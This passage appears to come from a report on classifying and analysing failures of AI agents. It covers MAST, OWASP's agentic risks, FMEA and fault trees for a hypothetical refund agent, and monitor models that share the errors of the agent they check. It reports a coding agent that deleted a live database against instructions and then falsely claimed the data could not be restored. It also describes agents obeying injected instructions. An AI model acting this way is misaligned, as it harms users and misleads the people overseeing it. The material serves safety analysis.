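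The early score of 0.24 shows that even experts who had helped to make the categories couldn't apply the first draft consistently. The later scores are high, but they come from a handful of traces and from three people who had worked out the definitions together. Someone with only the written definitions might agree with them less. Nobody appears to have tested MAST with outsiders, as was done for HFACS with 125 people.

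Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels. It matched the human annotators 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 74%. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a model that often answers "no" will be right much of the time. The published collection has since grown to more than 1,600 annotated traces, but the human annotators tested their agreement with each other on only 15.

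Other models may assign different labels. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three further models judged why multi-agent systems had failed, and they disagreed about the detailed causes despite having the same material and definitions. Some disagreement was to be expected, because they saw only the system's final answer and the correct one, and a final answer seldom reveals whether one agent ignored another.

#### Repairs based on MAST

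Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to choose repairs for two systems. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. The other system, built with a toolkit called AG2, solves mathematics problems. In each, they first rewrote the agents' instructions, for instance to clarify roles and add a checking step. Separately, they changed how the agents worked together, so that in ChatDev work went back for revision until a senior agent approved it, and in AG2 a separate agent checked the answer.

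| System and test | Original | New instructions | New arrangement of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain was on writing whole programs, where ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. With GPT-4, the new arrangement of agents barely helped with mathematics. The results show that the diagnoses were good enough to suggest useful repairs. It is unknown whether MAST was necessary, because nobody compared these repairs with ones that an engineer chose after reading the same traces without it.

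Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later worked with IBM researchers to apply MAST to agents that handle faults in IT systems. They wanted to replace a single success rate with a profile of how each model fails. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also used MAST on traces from newer models, and found that incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% of failed runs and half of successful ones with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

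A MAST code describes something that happened in the run but does not by itself explain the failure. Maintainers can't tell from a catalogue of failures alone how common the same mistake is in successful runs, so they should code some of those too.

### Microsoft, OWASP and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents. The team based it on its tests and on discussions with specialists inside and outside the company. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from older ones that agents make worse. For example, an attacker impersonating an agent is a new security failure, while an agent misinterpreting its instructions is an older safety failure. The taxonomy is meant for people designing or testing an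 agent, and includes attacks that had not yet harmed anyone. MAST contains no attacks, and AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts errors by the part of the agent where they occur, also covers ordinary mistakes.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025:

- ASI01, goal hijacking: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.
- ASI02, tool misuse: an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
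- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: a weakness in access controls lets somebody act with rights they should not have.
- ASI04, supply chain weaknesses: an outside tool, model or plug-in brings in a flaw or an attack.
- ASI05, unexpected code execution: the agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: an attacker plants false information in material that the agent stores or retrieves.
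- ASI07, insecure communication between agents: an attacker reads, alters or forges their messages.
- ASI08, cascading failures: one fault spreads through connected agents.
- ASI09, exploitation of trust: people accept harmful advice or approve a harmful action because they trust the agent.
- ASI10, rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended behaviour.

OWASP designed the list to help engineers set priorities, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify real cases. Of the registry's 487 records of publicly disclosed events, 451 fall within the list's scope and have at least one OWASP code. The other 36 are marked as outside it. Since the categories overlap, a record can have several codes, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the totals as a measure of how common each risk is.

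A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic. People who see an existing label tend to accept it unless it is plainly wrong, so a kappa from such a check would be inflated and nearly meaningless. A team that cannot afford two full sets of labels could still have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first person's labels.

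The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has to work without traces. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor start with the system's purpose, which outsiders usually know. The coder then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, uses them and expert knowledge to infer how the system probably worked, and from there infers the technical cause. The coder marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to a passage in the news reports, with a note explaining the reasoning.

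Pittaras and McGregor illustrate this with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The reports make it clear that the system's purpose was translation. Earlier cases include a translation program that paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". From these cases and expert knowledge of translation software, the coder infers that the system used a neural network and that the likely cause was biased or limited training data. This is reasonable, but Facebook's records might show otherwise. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12% of the database, their labels were split roughly evenly between "known" and "potential". Anyone who counts causes from this taxonomy should count the two groups separately.

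### One deleted database under three schemes

Kumar and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Much of what the public knows comes from posts by the user, a software investor named Jason Lemkin. By his account, the agent erased records on more than 1,200 executives and then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore them. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones.

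The codes below are one plausible reading of the public accounts.

| Scheme | Codes | What the codes bring out |
|---|---|---|
| HFACS | An unsafe act; the technological environment; inadequate supervision; operational processes | The conditions that let one command destroy live data |
| MAST | Disobeying the task specification; probably checking the result wrongly | What the agent did in the run |
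| OWASP | ASI02, tool misuse; perhaps ASI10, rogue agents | Which security control was missing |

HFACS works well at the upper levels. Before the run began, the agent could already reach the live database from where it wrote code, no one had to approve a destructive command, and Replit had released the product in that state. The company's announced repair addresses the first of these conditions.

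The bottom level of HFACS is harder to apply to agents because it separates errors from violations. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule commits a violation, while one who forgets the rule makes an error. The agent had received the instruction, but the public accounts don't establish whether the instruction was still in the text it was processing when it issued the command. Even a full trace might not show which category applies, since "wilful disregard" is hard to define for a language model. A version of HFACS for agents would do better to replace the violation category with something observable, such as whether the agent acted against an instruction that was present in its input at that step.

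MAST places the failure in the run. The agent disobeyed its instructions, and its false statement that the data was beyond recovery suggests that it checked wrongly or didn't check. If the trace showed the agent acknowledging the freeze and then deleting the database, the coder could also record a mismatch between reasoning and action. But MAST doesn't record that the agent had access to live data, so readers of a catalogue that used only MAST might rewrite the prompt and leave the access unchanged.

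With OWASP's list, the coder can rule out goal hijacking because there is no sign of an attacker. Tool misuse fits best, since the agent had legitimate access to the database and used it destructively, and this category suggests limiting what a tool may do. A second coder could reasonably choose "rogue agents" because the agent ignored its orders. If only the first code on a record counts towards the totals, the two coders would count the same deletion under different categories.

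The HFACS levels are the most valuable of the three for a general catalogue because they cover the conditions around the agent. MAST is a good supplement when the trace is available.

### Faults that spoil a taxonomy

Classification schemes often make the mistake of putting causes and harms in the same list. Prompt injection is a cause and a data leak is a harm, so one event can belong under both. Microsoft's taxonomy, for example, lists incorrect permissions, which are a cause, alongside an organisation's loss of knowledge, which is a harm. This matters little in a checklist for designers, but it would make a count of incidents unreliable.

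Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, takes the solution from banks, which record the cause, the event and the impact separately. An incident can have several causes and several impacts but only one main event, so each incident is counted once in the totals. In the Replit case, the causes would include the agent's access to live data, the event would be an agent exceeding its limits, and the impact would be the lost records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a database can also hold separate taxonomies of causes and harms, because people use them to answer different questions. The AI Incident Database does this, though it has not applied any of its taxonomies to every incident.

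Overlapping categories are harder to avoid. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, the agents settled on a compromise near the middle of their estimates. This behaviour didn't match any single MAST failure mode. The closest was FM-2.4, which the paper describes as agents working from different interpretations of the same target. MAST itself and *LumiMAS* (2025) use FM-2.4 to mean withholding information from other agents. Two catalogues could therefore report the same number of FM-2.4 failures but use the label for different errors.

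Written rules for telling similar categories apart help coders agree. Politano classifies an event as "unauthorised execution" if hostile input redirected the agent, and as an "autonomous policy violation" if not. The rule is clear, but a coder without the trace may not know whether there was an attacker. Forcing a choice would then record a guess as fact, so the catalogue should also allow "unknown".

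"Unknown" should stay separate from "other", which is for cases where the coder knows what happened but has no category for it. A growing "other" class shows that the scheme no longer fits its cases. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in a taxonomy of responses to AI risks, such as audits and access controls. Its designers had compiled it from published frameworks. Of the 23,994 labels given to responses described in thousands of news articles, 9,629 (40%) fell outside the taxonomy. Companies and regulators had often restricted a product, gone to court, paid money or denied that there was a problem, and the taxonomy had no good place for these responses.

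Pittaras and McGregor avoid an "other" class by letting coders create new labels as they need them. Coders may then invent several names for the same failure, so an editor has to merge them from time to time. A fixed list with a short written description for every "other" case is easier to maintain, as long as someone regularly reads the descriptions and adds categories for the ones that recur.

Categories also go out of date when the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the AI methods used before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. MAST may already be going out of date. Its designers studied agents that shared one workspace and one coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private records and act for different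 people. Three of MAST's failure modes (repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations) don't arise there. New failures appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could do the job.

Maintainers need to revise a catalogue's categories to keep up with current failures, but if they revise them freely, a rise in one kind of error may only reflect a new definition. The names of categories also change. *LumiMAS* calls MAST's first heading "specification issues", while later users call it "system design issues". The American military numbers its revisions of HFACS, and Sluss's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0* explains the latest changes to the people who apply them. A catalogue of agent failures can do the same and store the version number with every code. When a new version comes out, coders should label a sample of old incidents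 under both versions, so that readers can see how much of any apparent trend comes from the revision.

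## Examining how each part can fail before it does

An incident catalogue records failures that have already happened. Engineers would rather find a failure while the design is still on paper, and they have two standard methods for this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one part at a time and works out what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works back from one bad outcome to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

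### Failure mode and effects analysis

The American military published a manual for FMEA in 1949, according to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration*. NASA used the method on the Apollo programme, and car makers took it up in the 1970s after the trouble with Ford's Pinto. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA with developing the method, but NASA didn't exist until 1958, so the military probably came first.

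The best-known version of the military procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). An analyst who follows it does roughly this:

1. Draw a diagram of the system and decide how finely to divide it into parts.
2. Write down what counts as a failure of each part.
3. List the ways in which each part could fail, known as its failure modes. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak.
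4. Trace the effect of each failure mode on the part itself, on the assembly around it and on the whole system.
5. Note how an operator or a maintenance crew would discover the failure, and what they could do to limit it.
6. Grade the worst consequence it could have, from Category I (catastrophic) to Category IV (minor).
7. Rank the failure modes by combining severity with how often each is likely to occur.
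8. Change the design, starting with the catastrophic and critical failures.

The analyst also lists single failure points, which are parts whose failure would bring down the whole system because nothing else can take over.

According to the foreword, the most common criticism of such analyses was that they did little to improve designs. Analysts often finished too late or worked apart from the designers. The procedure also excludes software. A valve can fail in only a few ways, but a language model can produce almost any text, so no list of its failure modes could be complete. It is more practical to list the steps of an agent's task and ask how each one could go wrong.

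### A worksheet for a refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, finds the order, applies the shop's refund policy and works out the amount. A second language model, the checker, reviews the proposed refund. If the checker approves, the agent pays through a payment tool and writes to the customer.

Manufacturers usually score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The scores below are invented. A real team would have to settle many of its scores by discussion.

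| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | The agent obeys instructions hidden in it | An attacker collects refunds until somebody notices | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Find the order | The agent opens another customer's order | The wrong person gets the money and sees private details | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Apply the policy | The agent uses an old version | The shop pays claims it should refuse | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
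| Work out the amount | The agent refunds the whole order instead of one item | The shop overpays | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Pay | The payment tool responds slowly and the agent tries again | The customer gets two refunds | 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 |
| Write to the customer | The agent announces a refund that never went through | The customer waits and then complains | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

The worksheet is useful even without the numbers, because most rows suggest a fix. The payment tool could reject a second refund for the same item. Ordinary software could check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the message. The shop could make both changes before the agent handles any refunds.

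### Why 144 need not outrank 140

Opening the wrong order has the highest risk priority number, at 8 × 3 × 6 = 144, and obeying hidden instructions has the second highest, at 10 × 2 × 7 = 140. These numbers don't justify fixing the first problem rather than the second, though a manager with time to fix only one might use them that way.

The three scales are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than 8 by an unspecified amount. Here, 8 might be a few hundred pounds and an angry customer, while 10 is an emptied bank account. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that multiplying ordinal scores has no clear meaning.

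The ranking can reverse even if nobody changes a score. Suppose each extra point triples the loss, the number of occurrences or the number of cases that nobody catches, depending on the scale. The expected loss then depends on the sum of the scores, not their product. The sums are 8 + 3 + 6 = 17 for the wrong order and 10 + 2 + 7 = 19 for the hidden instructions. Two extra points triple the expected loss twice, so the hidden instructions would cost the shop nine times as much.

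Shebl and colleagues list further oddities of the multiplication, drawing on earlier work in engineering:

- Only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000 can result from it. The largest is 1,000 and the next is 900, with nothing in between.
- Very different failures can get the same number. There are 24 combinations of scores that produce 60, and two of them appear in the refund worksheet.
- A one-point change matters more in some rows than in others. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

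Some users add a rule to keep a low number from hiding a severe failure. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (Schuller, Burns and colleagues, 2017) describes a cancer clinic that treated a failure as high risk if its number exceeded 100 or its severity was 9 or 10. Under that rule, hidden instructions would stay on the shop's urgent list even if the team scored them 10 × 1 × 3 = 30. Hospitals still use the basic multiplication. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports its use in a department for children and adolescents.

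### The healthcare version

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, tried the industrial method and found it didn't suit patient care. DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues (2002), in *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, report that staff kept giving a severity of 10, the score for a failure that could cause death or injury, because most failures in patient care could injure somebody. With nearly every failure scored 10, the scale couldn't help staff set priorities.

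The VA's replacement, introduced in 2001, has five steps. The hospital chooses a risky process, assembles a team, draws the process as a flow chart, analyses the hazards, and decides on actions and how to measure their results. DeRosier and colleagues recommend including someone who doesn't know the process, since an outsider may question practices the others take for granted. They also advise teams to keep the topic small. One hospital planned to review how it dispensed all medicines, realised the task was too large, and settled on medicines taken by mouth.

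To analyse the hazards, the team first looks up each failure mode in a matrix from VA National Center for Patient Safety's *The Basics of Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2001):

| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Occasional (several times in one to two years) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Uncommon (sometime in two to five years) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
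| Remote (sometime in five to thirty years) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The team then answers up to four questions:

1. Is the score 8 or higher? If so, go to question 3.
2. If not, is this step a single point weakness, where one failure would make the whole process fail or harm a patient? If not, stop.
3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that somebody would notice it before it did any damage? If so, stop. Otherwise, look for causes and act on them.

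DeRosier and colleagues illustrate the questions with gas cylinders. Relying only on a cylinder's colour to identify the gas is a single point weakness, because paint can chip and colours look different in poor light. Connectors that fit only the right gas are an effective control. A missing label is an obvious hazard.

In the blood test example, an order that never reaches the laboratory scores only 4, so a simple cut-off at 8 would exclude it. The team still has to deal with it, because the test can't happen without the order and nothing else would catch the mistake.

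The VA presents the matrix as a replacement for calculating a risk priority number, but every score in it is the product of two numbers from 1 to 4. A remote catastrophe therefore scores 4, the same as a frequent nuisance. Question 2, about single point weaknesses, can keep the team from dismissing the catastrophe. If the shop's team judged an attack through hidden instructions to be catastrophic but remote, it would score 4 and go to question 2. If the agent could pay out on its own, the attack would be a single point weakness, and the team would have to act unless ordinary software already enforced a firm limit on refunds. With such a limit, the team could stop at question 3.

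### Failures that teams overlook

A team can score only the failures it thinks of. Shebl and colleagues tested this with two teams from hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust. Both teams examined how the hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the teams' results with three years of the trust's incident reports.

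The teams had foreseen the kind of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Perhaps the teams focused on how staff could do each step badly and didn't consider that staff might skip it. A team working on the refund agent could make the same mistake, and the worksheet above has no row for a customer whose message the agent never answers.

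The teams also expected failures to happen much more often than the incident reports suggested. This is weaker evidence against them, because hospital reporting systems miss most harmful events. The teams' estimates may have been more accurate than the rates in the database.

Incident catalogues are therefore a good place to start a worksheet. The shop's team could read published cases of agents that misused payment tools and a sample of its own agent's traces before anyone suggests a failure mode from memory.

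### A fault tree for the same agent

FMEA examines one failure at a time, but the shop has a checker so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. A fault tree shows how failures combine. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to Bell Laboratories, which used it in 1962 to assess a missile's launch controls, and reports that Boeing adopted it for civil aircraft in 1966. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) instead credits the nuclear industry, which later did much to develop the method.

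The analyst puts the bad outcome at the top and connects it to its causes through gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The refund agent's tree looks like this:

- The shop pays a wrong refund if both of these happen (AND):
  - The agent proposes a wrong refund, for any of these reasons (OR):
    - it opens the wrong order;
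    - it misapplies the policy;
    - it obeys hidden instructions.
  - The checker fails to stop the refund, for either of these reasons (OR):
    - it overlooks the error;
    - it is offline, and the software pays anyway.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the outcome, so that removing any one of them would prevent it. This tree has six, because each of the agent's three errors can combine with either of the checker's two failures. Every cut set contains two failures, so the tree shows no single failure point in the design.

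If the analyst knows how often each failure happens, the tree also gives a probability for the outcome. Independent failures multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate they add up, near enough, as long as they are rare. Suppose the agent's three errors together affect 2% of requests, and the checker fails to stop 5% of wrong refunds:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Out of 10,000 requests, the agent gets 200 wrong and the checker lets 10 of those through.

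### When the agent and its checker make the same mistake

The multiplication is valid only if the agent's errors are no harder for the checker to spot than the errors behind the 5% figure. Suppose the agent and the checker run on the same language model. The shop's policy gives customers 30 days from purchase, but the model tends to count from delivery. The agent approves a late claim, and the checker makes the same mistake and approves it too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

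If the checker can't detect 20% of the agent's errors for this reason, and misses 5% of the rest, the sum becomes:

0.02 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048, or 0.48%

The 10,000 requests produce 200 errors. The checker passes all 40 of the shared errors and 8 of the other 160, so the shop pays 48 wrong refunds instead of the 10 it expected.

Other improvements to the checker hardly help. Halving its ordinary miss rate to 2.5% would only reduce the 48 wrong refunds to 44. Adding a second checker on the same model would leave at least 40, however accurate it was otherwise. In the fault tree, the shared miscount belongs under both inputs of the AND gate. That makes it a minimal cut set on its own, so the design had a single point of failure despite the checker.

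The 0.1% estimate also depends on how the shop measured the 5%. If it sampled the agent's real errors and counted how many the checker passed, the 5% already includes the shared errors, and 0.1% is a fair estimate for similar requests. If it tested the checker on mistakes its staff invented, the 5% could be far too low for the agent's real mistakes, because staff tend to invent mistakes that people find easy to imagine.

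#### How often different models make the same errors

A checker model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question on the Helm leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

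With other features held equal, models from the same company agreed in their errors only modestly more often, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on Helm. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A company that buys the most accurate checker available may therefore get one that makes the same mistakes as the agent.

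Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The grading model gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it would have chosen the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, most of all those from its own company.

These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random guessers. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models appear to share an error when both were right.

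*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. It compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlations for the three pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, though those figures come from earlier research and the comparison is rough.

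Neither study tested agents or refund checkers, so neither gives a better figure than the invented 20%. But both give reason not to start by assuming that errors are independent. Shared errors may also partly explain why a separate checking agent barely helped GPT-4 in Cemri and colleagues' mathematics tests, although nobody tested that.

Using a different model also doesn't remove other shared causes of failure. If the shop gives both models last year's policy, both will apply it, whichever company built them. A check in ordinary software, such as one that compares the purchase date with the claim date, would be more independent than another language model. Its programmer could still misunderstand the policy, but probably not in the same way as the models.

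### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers use the same kind of calculation to satisfy regulators. American and European rules define a catastrophic failure as one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of those on board. Designers must show that each such failure can be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Less serious failures have looser targets, such as once in 10 million hours for the next class down.

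The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an airliner might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-10-million rate equally among them.

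Engineers cannot confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours by flying the aircraft, because a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. They instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the rates in a fault tree. If each of three independent hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

That result also assumes that the failures are independent. In 1989, the fan disc of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. If a single event can disable all three once in 10 million hours, the true risk is about 100 times the multiplied figure.

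In addition to the sum, regulators therefore require designers to look for causes that several failures could share, for example by checking what else a bursting engine could hit. Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The sums presuppose conditions that an airliner's parts largely meet and the refund agent does not:

- The parts stay the same. A hydraulic pump made next year will be very like this year's, but the shop can switch to a new model or rewrite the agent's instructions overnight. Any error rate it had measured would then describe an agent it no longer uses.
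- Engineers know the failure rates. Airlines run thousands of identical pumps and record their faults. The agent's 2% depends on which requests customers happen to send, and it could double during a sale with complicated discounts.
- The uses have limits. An airliner flies within a set range of speeds, heights and weights, whereas customers can write anything to the agent. An attacker can also keep trying until a message works and then send it a thousand times, so an average over ordinary requests says little about attacks.

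Aviation regulators don't accept a failure rate for software as they would for a pump, because the same software with the same input will repeat its mistake in every aircraft. Instead, they require stricter development and testing for software whose errors would have worse consequences. A one-in-a-billion failure target for an AI agent would be a requirement that aviation doesn't place even on conventional software.

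### How AI researchers have used these methods

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a framework for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it. They had studied how the aerospace, medical device and finance industries conduct audits. Their audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: review what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: identify the people involved in building the system, and begin an FMEA to decide which risks to test first.
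3. Collecting artefacts: gather the documents that describe the data and the model.
4. Testing: try to make the system fail, and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: decide whether to release the system, and plan how to reduce the remaining risks.

In this framework, auditors use the FMEA to decide what to test, which addresses the old complaint that the analysis is done too late to change anything. The framework also covers harms to people who never use the system, whom a manufacturer's worksheet can easily leave out. But Raji and colleagues illustrated it with hypothetical cases, including a photo booth that detects smiles, so their work shows how such an audit could run without measuring how many failures it would find. The auditors also work for the company they audit, and it can ignore their findings.

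Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, used language models to read incident reports and suggest potential causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe this approach as fault tree analysis. Mylius hopes it could combine information about causes from many past incidents. But a model may suggest a plausible cause that nothing in the report supports, so a catalogue should label the model's suggestions "potential".

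Drafting a new tree with a language model has similar risks. In an example from *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Microsoft's Copilot drafted a tree for a system that works only if at least two of its three components, A, B and C, work. The system therefore fails if A and B fail, if A and C fail, or if B and C fail. Copilot's tree looked plausible but left out the combination of B and C. An expert can spot this omission at once in such a small tree but could easily miss it in one with hundreds of branches, and the calculated risk would then be too low.

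*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a safer arrangement, in which the human analyst builds the tree and the model only suggests further causes. The analyst can reject a bad suggestion after a moment's thought, but if the model drafts the whole tree, the analyst has to work out which causes are missing.

Studies of AI agents have mostly supplied lists of failure modes that teams can use in their worksheets. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts 15 failure modes into three groups: faults in the model's reasoning, in its input and context, and in the system around it. *Diagnosing with Insights* also has three groups, for errors in reasoning, in the order and control of steps, and in actions. A team can go through such lists for each step of its agent's task. For the refund agent, somebody who reads "insufficient context" might remember that the agent never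 sees the delivery date. Somebody who reads "distribution shift", which means that real requests come to differ from the ones used in tests, might ask what happens after a product recall.

Work on groups of agents has also begun to cover common-cause failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists failures that cascade from one agent to the next, as well as "monoculture collapse". A monoculture here is a group of agents built on the same or very similar models. Monoculture collapse deserves its own row in a worksheet, because an analyst who examines each agent separately won't find it.

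### What remains when nobody knows the rates

A team can use most of the analysis without knowing how often its agent errs. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) describes minimal cut sets as the main way to use a fault tree to find what can go wrong, and finding them requires no probabilities. The team can start with the cut sets that contain only one failure, which for the refund agent means the shared miscount of the 30 days. Moving the date check into ordinary software removes that single point of failure, however often the miscount would have happened.

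The tree also exposes bad default settings. In one branch, the checker is offline and the software pays refunds anyway. The shop could change the software to hold every refund until the checker is back, and it can see that this is safer without estimating how often the checker goes offline. Customers would wait longer, but the shop can decide before an outage whether to accept that.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies of this kind for reducing risk without calculating probabilities. Besides FMEA, they include designing a system to fail safely, making it stronger than it needs to be, and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. The refund agent, for example, could have its own payment account with only a small balance. If the payment tool also blocks any refund above £100, and any after the fiftieth in a day, the agent can pay out at most £5,000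 a day. That limit holds whether the agent errs in 2% of cases or in all of them, as long as the agent can't change it.

Without rates, the shop can't tell whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept, or which of two cut sets of the same size deserves attention first. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that fault trees become unwieldy for large systems and hardly capture time, so the refund tree would not distinguish between a checker that fails before the agent's mistake and one that fails after it. Both methods also start from a failure, so they can miss an accident in which every part works as designed.

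Shebl and colleagues warn hospitals that an FMEA is valid only for a limited time, because treatments, guidelines and equipment change. An agent can change much faster than a hospital ward, so the shop's team would need to review the worksheet whenever the shop changed the model, the instructions or what the payment tool allows. The team would also need to add a row for every incident nobody had foreseen.

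## Investigating a serious incident as a failure of the whole system

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks the refund agent for £60 and also asks her bank to reverse the card payment. The agent finds that the shop owes her the money and pays it. The bank follows its own rules and returns another £60. The shop has lost £60 although every part worked as designed, so an analyst who examined each part separately would find nothing to repair.

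The sociologist Charles Perrow, the psychologist James Reason and the engineer Nancy Leveson each explained why some accidents cannot be understood by examining a system's parts alone. They disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable and what an investigator should look for.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Other instruments also misled them, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

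Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first was interactive complexity, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways nobody had planned or could easily see. The second was tight coupling, meaning that one event followed another so quickly that operators had little time to step in. In a system with both properties, he argued, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster. He called such accidents normal because they are inevitable, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. He thought society might do better to redesign some technologies radically or give them up.

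Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents but reject Perrow's conclusions about whole industries. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which scored fairly low on his chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly from its accident record, which would make the argument circular.

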